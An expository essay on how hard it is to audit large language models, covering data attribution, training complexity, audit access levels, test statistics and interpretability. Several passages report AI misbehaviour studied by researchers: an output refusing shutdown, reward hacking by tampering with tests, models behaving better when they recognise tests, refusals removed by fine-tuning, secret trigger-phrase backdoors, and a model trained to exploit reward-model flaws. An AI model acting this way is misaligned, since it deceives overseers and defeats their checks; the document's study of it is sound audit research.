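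In a simple case, a model has one parameter, its guess, which is the same for every input, and its error is ½(guess − target)². If its 100 training numbers average 3, the best guess is 3. The gradient for a training number of 13 is 3 − 13 = −10, and the gradient for a test target of 2 is 3 − 2 = 1. The curvature is 1. Multiplying the test gradient, the inverse of the curvature and the training gradient gives a score of 1 × 1 × (−10) = −10. Dividing by 100 gives a predicted drop of 0.1 in the test error if the 13 is removed. Retraining without it moves the guess to 2.899 and lowers the test error from 0.5 to 0.404, a drop of 0.096.

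For a language model, the Hessian H is hard to invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and standard methods would need on the order of 10²⁷ steps to invert it, several hundred times the computation used to train Trinity Large. Other methods multiply a gradient by the inverse without computing the inverse explicitly, but the traditional ones can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

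Researchers therefore approximate H. The crudest method leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly. TRAK and TrackStar both work with compressed gradients, and TrackStar estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 3,072 × 3,072 weights, that part of the Hessian has 89 trillion entries, while the two tables together have 19 million.

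*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs tested was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so an auditor shouldn't expect to trace an output to just one. The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they warned that in neural networks, influence functions poorly match the effect of actually removing training data.

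The formula assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum, where the error surface curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, at a point where the surface may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes for this change what the score estimates.

### How well the estimates hold up

A high-scoring example may not contain what the auditor is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or state a certain fact, so they knew which sentences the models had learned it from. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

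Repetition, which is common in large corpora, makes it harder to trace what a model learned to specific training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with four billion parameters and tested how well attribution methods found the source documents. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were unique.

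Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods combine scores. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. The usual error measure also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token the model predicts with 99% probability therefore keeps only a hundredth of its weight. When they removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The correction also helped in a removal test on a separate set of facts. After they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40% with the correction, compared with 8% without it.

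*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a more exact method, which avoids the Hessian by working backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how the output depends on each example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted ranking of the errors with the real one. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. For a language model with two billion parameters, they removed 1% of the data from a short second round of training and got 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Accuracy declined when they removed more. The method takes three to five times as much computation as the training run it analyses, and the auditor has to repeat it for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for ways to share that computation among many outputs.

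MAGIC has not worked as well for training from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models with 86 and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic alongside ordinary web text. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 45% of the scores overflowed. After a repair, the scores' correlation with the results of real retraining was about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance in their test. Over stretches of 100 steps, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for the larger model. But when the researchers changed the random starting point, the batch size or the training algorithm, the scores ranked the same blocks of text in an almost unrelated order.

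Patterns for whole categories of text carried over from run to run. Lee and colleagues also removed one category at a time and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Without the passages that explained calculations in words, it still solved about 144. An auditor with the data and the training code can run this kind of experiment on a small model to find which kind of text a skill depended on. No method has yet passed such a test for a single document in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

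## How training and running methods have become more elaborate

Developers can turn the same training text into very different systems, so even an auditor with a complete copy of that text could not say how a model came to behave as it does. Developers can connect the layers differently, train in a different sequence of stages, and let the finished model do more or less computation before it answers. Algorithmic sophistication refers to how many procedures a system combines in its architecture, its training pipeline and the way it runs, and how closely these procedures depend on one another. It has no standard unit, so judging it means going through a current system step by step.

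### Hybrid attention and distant layers

In a standard transformer, the attention stage compares each token with all earlier ones, so the model must keep an entry for every token it has processed. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers do this, according to Raschka. The other 69 keep a table of fixed size. For each token, these layers compute a key and a value, look up the key in the table, and adjust the table so that the key returns something closer to the new value. If two keys overlap, storing the second also changes what the table returns for the first.

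A fixed table saves memory but can't hold everything. A table of sixty-four 16-bit numbers holds 1,024 bits, while a thousand random ten-digit phone numbers take about 33,000. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model with a memory of 64 numbers on exact lookups. Its error rate was 99.4%, and it dropped to zero when they added one layer of full attention. That layer also added memory, so the comparison was not equal. They argue that a model needs both kinds of access, but they offer only as a conjecture that this is why the industry is moving to hybrids. Lower running costs would also explain the trend.

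An outsider can see how much weight each earlier token received in a full-attention layer, but a table layer combines the earlier tokens, and separating them requires replaying the text from the beginning. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, adds a selector that chooses up to 2,048 tokens for each of the 24 attention layers to use. If the selector skips the sentence that should have decided a case, the outsider has to explain the selector as well.

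Layers also depend on one another in new ways. Usually each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer receives only that total. Kimi K3 divides its layers into eight groups, and later layers can draw on the results of individual earlier groups, in proportions that vary with the text. Another model, GLM-5.4, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each weight in those layers is used at two points in the calculation. An outsider can still retrace a prediction with the weights, the program that connects the layers and the exact input.

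### The training pipeline

Pretraining comes first. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and its average error is the pretraining loss. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the average uncertainty fell from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to one among 2.1. To repeat this stage, an outsider would need the corpus in its exact order, the initial weights, the code and a very large computer.

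Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The American company Fireworks, for example, fine-tuned Kimi K3 to reason more briefly. Someone who compares the weights from before and after can see that they changed, but needs the examples to find out why.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times and a test program accepts two of the solutions. The average score is 0.5, so the accepted attempts are 0.5 above average and the others 0.5 below. A common method then makes every token in the accepted attempts more probable and every token in the rejected ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. If an accepted solution passed only because it tampered with the test, training makes tampering more likely too.

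Anthropic runs thousands of such environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. To reconstruct this stage, an outsider would need every environment, every scoring program and the attempts the model made during the run. In the article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues against limiting pretraining alone, partly because developers would then rely more on reinforcement learning. He compares four Claude models that went through the later stages at the same time. In an automated audit, the smallest had the worst misalignment score (3.19) and the largest had the best (2.67). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its score.

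Developers also train models on the outputs of other "teacher" models, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the computation to train. DistilBERT's behaviour can stem from examples that only the teacher was trained on, so an outsider would also need the teacher's training history to trace it.

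Models now help design the pipeline itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and plays some part in more than 90% of it (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). An outsider who asks why a run used a particular setting may therefore find that no person chose it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give independent evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams.

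### Reasoning, tools and agents

A reasoning model writes a long working text before its answer, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Computing one token of Kimi K3 by hand would take a person about 6,600 years, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 132 million years. The program that picks each token usually does so with some randomness, and one different word early on can change the rest of the text. To reconstruct an answer, an outsider needs the complete working text, or the settings and random draws that produced it, but some companies show users only a summary of that text.

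Tools bring in material from outside the model. If a lending assistant searches the web for an applicant's employer, the decision depends on what the search returned at that moment. The page may have changed a week later, so an auditor needs a saved copy of every result.

When several agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) share the work, one agent's output becomes another's input. An error in their final report may have started in a message between two agents that no person read. Infobae reports that Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. They were not one team, but their number gives a sense of how much material the logs contain. Monitoring systems reviewed more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. To trace such an error, an outsider would need the messages,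 the tool results and the order in which they arrived, even if she understood the underlying model perfectly.

### Improving without growing

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279. Yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first full reasoning model, o1, had almost the same loss on OpenAI's data, but their scores on the index were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, so comparisons between the companies are rough.)

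One way to improve a model's answers without adding weights is to have it do more work when answering. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, because 0.75⁸ is 0.10. If it can recognise a correct solution, it can then answer correctly most of the time. Reinforcement learning can also make the successful approach more likely on the first attempt, by changing the values of the weights without adding any.

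Older models also performed worse for a given amount of training computation. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of computation to train.

Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that reinforcement learning and the amount of computation per answer both increased over the same few months, so it is hard to say which caused the faster rise.

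Pretraining has recently begun contributing to model improvement again. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation.

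### Better methods or more computation

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress also cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives growth in effective compute of about 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for 53% of that growth (ln 6 / ln 30 ≈ 0.53).

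Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares its own figures with a 2024 estimate of about threefold, also by Ho and colleagues. The shares in the table are based on the assumption that computation grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods | Share of growth in effective compute |
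|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 3× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess and range | 10× (2–50×) | 59% (30–71%) |
| MIRI (models from 2023–2025) | 16–60× | 63–72% |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure is for matching a level that another model has already reached, and it includes the training stages after pretraining. All the estimates depend on guesses about how much computation companies used.

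Kaplan is in a better position to know about Anthropic's models. He says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Ten thousand times GPT-3's computation would be about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 30 times Kaplan's figure. Either a company can lead without one of the largest training runs, or outside estimates of those runs are too high, or both.

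Outsiders can't easily check what produced Anthropic's gains. The evaluation organisation METR had access to internal information when it studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Moonshot publishes the size of Kimi K3 on a model card, but companies have strong reasons to keep their best training methods secret.

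Computation and methods are also hard to separate. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in computation drives algorithmic progress. Some methods also save more computation at larger scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM, an older type of language network, at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

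A method can become more efficient without becoming more complicated. Most of the gains in those experiments came from the switch to transformers and from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more text. Following that advice only means choosing a different model size and amount of training text. Epoch AI suspects that much of the remaining progress comes from better data. So even if Kaplan is right about the cause of recent gains, models haven't necessarily become harder to understand to the same degree. Reasoning, tools and agents more clearly make models harder to understand, because they add steps that an auditor has to follow.

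### Why training itself is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, look for the causes of learning opacity, which remains even when developers have all the code and data. They compare training to complex systems in nature and identify three shared properties: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings, which for a network are its training data. Their argument covers networks that learn from labelled examples and pass information in one direction.

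A curve with two valleys shows how sensitivity to the starting point can arise. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error is

w⁴/4 + w³/3 − w² + 3

The curve has a shallow valley at w = 1, where the error is 2.58, and a deep one at w = −2, where the error is 0.33. A hilltop at w = 0 separates them. Gradient descent, the usual training rule, subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the weight at each step. Here the slope is w³ + w² − 2w and the multiple is 0.1. A run that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.06 after ten steps, 0.32 after twenty and 1.00 after forty. A run that starts at −0.01 reaches −0.06, −0.44 and −2.00 after the same numbers of steps. The first run ends with nearly eight times the error of the second, although their starting points differ by only 0.02.

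Stein and Raidl argue that in real networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the rule for drawing them at random. They cite experiments in which two rules that differed only in the spread of the weights led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. In 2015 work by He and colleagues, a network learned under one rule but failed to learn under the other. Developers can rarely predict such effects and often have to guess.

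But the case from 2015 has a simple explanation. Units that turn negative sums into zero halve the squared signal on average. The older rule for setting the starting weights ignored this loss, so a signal passing through 30 layers would shrink by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. He and colleagues doubled the variance of the starting weights, which cancels the loss at every layer. Researchers understood this sensitivity well enough to remove much of it, and the networks still learned by gradient descent.

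Feedback arises because each weight's adjustment depends on all the others. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, 2 and 0.1, and should output 1. It outputs 0.2, a shortfall of 0.8. The pull on each weight is the shortfall times the other weight, which is 0.08 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Adding 0.1 times its pull to each weight changes them to 2.008 and 0.26 and reduces the shortfall to 0.48. The pull on the first weight then rises to 0.12 because the second weight has grown. For models with billions of weights, nobody has found a usable formula for how each one changes during training. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, but Stein and Raidl warn that such experiments often favour the result the researchers hope for.

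Their third property is sensitivity to the training data, including the order of the examples. Some sensitivity is necessary, since a network that ignored its data would learn nothing. But when Koh and Liang changed a single training image too slightly for a viewer to notice, the trained model's answers flipped on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. The argument is stronger for prediction than for explanation. A meteorologist who cannot forecast a storm a month ahead may still be able to explain it afterwards. Developers also have the advantage that they can save every step of a training run, whereas meteorologists cannot record the weather that completely.

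### What scaling laws can predict

Scaling laws are a good test of that conclusion because they are regularities in the process that Stein and Raidl describe as complex. Hoffmann and colleagues could hardly have fitted one formula to hundreds of models if small chance differences at the start regularly sent training runs into valleys as different as 2.58 and 0.33. Large networks trained by similar methods must end up in valleys of about equal depth. Kaplan says that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for the right level of coarse detail, and average loss appears to be such a level.

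But these laws hold only for a given way of training. Kaplan's team recommended a different balance of parameters and text in 2020 than Hoffmann's team did two years later, and LSTMs and transformers improve at different rates as computation grows. Researchers also can't tell from a forecast of the loss what a model will be able to do. OpenAI says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and it expects more surprises as the loss falls further. Scaling laws also don't explain why two models with the same loss can make different predictions about the same loan applicant.

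The evidence is mixed at the level of single examples. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effect of removing training data almost perfectly for a short second round of training, so this kind of opacity can be reduced in some cases. But when Lee and colleagues applied the same method to a full training run, nearly half of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Small influences that multiply from step to step, as in the two-valley example, would produce that pattern, but so could a numerical weakness in the method.

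## Whether more complex systems are harder to audit

Few auditors see a model being trained. Most get a claim to check and either the finished system or only a way to send it questions. How much the system's complexity hinders an audit depends on the claim and on what the developer lets the auditors see.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and reads the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Some services offer a level between black-box and white-box access, showing the probability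 of each possible next token but not the model's internals.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model treats women worse than men. With black-box access, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the form doesn't ask for sex, she has nothing to vary, but the model may still infer it from the applicant's job or purchases. White-box access lets her check whether the model's activations separate men from women. If she can also see the training data, she might find that loan officers used to refuse women with the same records as men they approved, which would suggest where the bias came from.

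White-box access also speeds up the search for inputs that make a model fail. An auditor who sees only outputs has to try many prompts and keep the ones that work. With white-box access, she can use gradients to work out which changes to an input make a failure more likely. She can adjust an image pixel by pixel this way, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text the gradients only suggest which words to swap. Even so, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used text that people had first developed on an open model.

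An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that don't normally show in its answers. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely remove the refusals. A refusal in a black-box test therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability to comply.

Casper and colleagues also describe how access to a model's internals could help show that a behavior is absent. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics can only collect conversations and look for pandering if she has just the outputs. If she also has the activations, she can train a small classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier can't do it, that is better evidence that the chatbot isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics than finding no pandering in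 the conversations. But a simple classifier could miss information that the model stores in a more complex form.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such an audit gives concrete evidence about the system, and an auditor can easily repeat a query many times. She doesn't need to know anything about the model's inner workings, so the same procedure works for a three-weight credit score and for Kimi K3. But a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

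Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers without copying any weights, or work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

### Complexity and secrecy

Secrecy and complexity both hold auditors back, but disclosure removes only the secrecy.

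METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly illustrates the problem of secrecy, although it examined the company's rate of progress, not the workings of a model. METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

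Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Even a skilled statistician therefore can't judge from the public version whether the evidence better supports a factor of two or a factor of 1.3. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right decision.

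METR had seen the evidence but still found it hard to interpret. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. Disclosure would let more people work on interpreting the evidence but wouldn't by itself resolve the uncertainty.

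Secrecy can also mislead readers. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

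Companies can change how much they disclose without changing their models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

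### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor has access only to outputs, and the system passes every test. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

She can ask how large p could be if a clean run is to have at least a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

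p ≈ 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the same reason, a reader needs about 300 documents for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a hundred. After a million clean tests, the bound is three failures per million uses, so the clean record is still compatible with up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

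The 95% is a property of the test procedure. If a system's failure rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such audits would include at least one failed test.

The formula for interpreting test results doesn't include the model's number of parameters, so a million tests without a failure prove as much about a network with trillions of parameters as about a model with three weights, though each test takes more computation on the larger model.

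With the three-weight score, the auditor doesn't have to rely on sampling. The weight for late payments is −0.8, so she can see that one more late payment can never raise an applicant's score. No practical number of random tests could prove this for a large network. Casper and colleagues point out that, in general, a finite number of queries gives no guarantee without further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, assumes that the auditor draws her tests at random from the same mix of inputs that the system will receive in use, that she recognises every failure, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

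### What gets worse as abilities broaden

A credit-scoring model has one task, whereas people use a language model for contracts, medical questions and computer code, in dozens of languages. A low overall failure rate can therefore hide a much higher rate in one kind of use. Suppose a million random tests find no failures. With 95% confidence, the overall failure rate is then at most about 3 in a million, which allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. If one conversation in a thousand is in Icelandic, only about a thousand of the tests were in Icelandic, so the bound for Icelandic alone is about 3 in 1,000. That allows 3,000 failures in the million Icelandic uses, so all the failures that the overall bound allows could fall on Icelandic speakers.

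To get the stricter bound for every group, the auditor has to test each one separately. Forty kinds of task in 25 languages make 1,000 combinations, and a million tests for each add up to a billion. Someone also has to judge the answers. At one minute per answer, a million answers would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and a billion would take more than 8,000.

Random tests are also very unlikely to catch misbehaviour on rare inputs that somebody chooses on purpose. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and one ordinary prompt in a billion contains it, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of including it. The attacker who planted the phrase can trigger the behaviour every time. Gradients are more useful than further sampling for finding such inputs, though they don't guarantee success.

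Failures also become harder to recognise. If the auditor notices only a share d of them, the bound rises to

3/(d × n)

An auditor can easily spot a wrong sum, but a subtly bad research plan may look fine for months. If the auditor catches only half the failures, a million apparently clean tests allow for up to six failures per million uses, rather than the three they would allow if every failure were caught.

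METR has run into this problem in measuring what models can do. It rates a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a model can handle tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, an auditor who wanted human results to compare with on 300 such tasks would need 8,100 hours of skilled work, about four years for one person. METR also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to judge the answers to those, because a program can't simply check them.

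Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the largest Claude model in Kaplan's comparison may have done. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the rule of three applies only to its behaviour in tests, however many tests the auditor runs.

Parameter count doesn't directly cause these problems. A huge model that only sorted photographs of leaves would be much easier to test than a small one that ran a company's email. But larger models tend to be able to do more, so the models auditors examine are often both large and broad in what they can do.

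### Whether larger models are harder to take apart

An auditor who can't rely on sampling can try to find out how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow, but researchers have tested only parts of that claim.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Most such work at the time dealt with far smaller models. The usual methods still worked and identified a small set of components responsible for much of this behavior. The researchers described what some of these components tracked, roughly whether an answer was first, second or third in the list, but the description held only in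 part when random letters replaced the usual ones. Locating the components was therefore feasible in a model of that size, but explaining them was harder.

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether scale makes image networks easier to interpret. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit and others that hardly did, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine models and more than 100,000 responses, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. No newer model did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. These results concern single units, and superposition is a reason to expect single units to be a poor guide to any network with more features than units.

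*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a newer study, varies model design as well as size. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, and the six range from 160 million to about seven billion parameters. Transformers split each attention stage into heads, which work in parallel and compare tokens in different ways. Venkatesh wanted to know how many heads a model relies on for a given task. The set of components that carries out a task is called a circuit.

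Venkatesh tested all six models on three kinds of task. In the first, the model completes a sentence about two people, Mary and John, that breaks off after "John gave a mango to", so the right answer is "Mary". In the second, token A is followed by token B in a random sequence, and the model should predict B when A appears again. In the third, the model completes simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh switched off the heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80% of its performance on the task. For the third task, he did this twice, once with the facts each model knew and once with the facts that all three models in a family knew.

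| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts the model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off one to six heads was enough to break any circuit in the Qwen2.5 models, while breaking one in the Pythia models took up to 135. (For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on facts, the paper's text gives eight heads where its table gives one.) Within a family, size had no consistent effect. The smallest Pythia model has only 144 heads, and Venkatesh had to switch off 135 of them. On facts that each model knew, the number fell to 4 in the largest Pythia model. On the repeated sequences, the number rose slightly with size, although the smallest model couldn't do that task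 and so had no working circuit to break.

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention. In a standard transformer such as Pythia, each attention head has its own weights for computing keys, which other tokens are matched against, and values, which those tokens take in. In Qwen2.5, several heads share these weights. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values. Developers adopted this design to save memory, and Venkatesh suggests that it also makes large models easier to study.

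Shared keys and values may not be the cause, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenization and training method, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded prompts for facts. He says that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. The counts may not be comparable either. Switching off one shared set in the largest Qwen2.5 model disrupts seven heads at once, so a count of one there can cover more heads than a count of one in Pythia.

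It is also unclear how much a low count helps an auditor. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. All later layers depend on that layer's output, so a head there could be essential to a task without containing any of the relevant knowledge. Disabling it could stop the model from doing the task without showing how the model does it.

The Qwen2.5 models had a practical advantage for monitoring because the same heads mattered for easy and hard facts, whereas in Pythia the important heads changed. An auditor who bases an alarm on a few heads needs them to stay relevant when the questions change. The study is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine how spread out a circuit is in small models, but how far this carries over to the largest ones is unknown. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the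 study, and nearly all of them appear to be in experts, which neither family has.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whole audits. They gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented a list of flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents.

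Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, elicited revealing behaviour from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which split the model's activations into parts that are easier to label.

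All four teams audited the same model, so its complexity can't explain why one failed. The difference in access is the most likely reason, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also have played a part. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with only one of the two. The training data was unusually helpful in this game because it included documents that explicitly described the flaws. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

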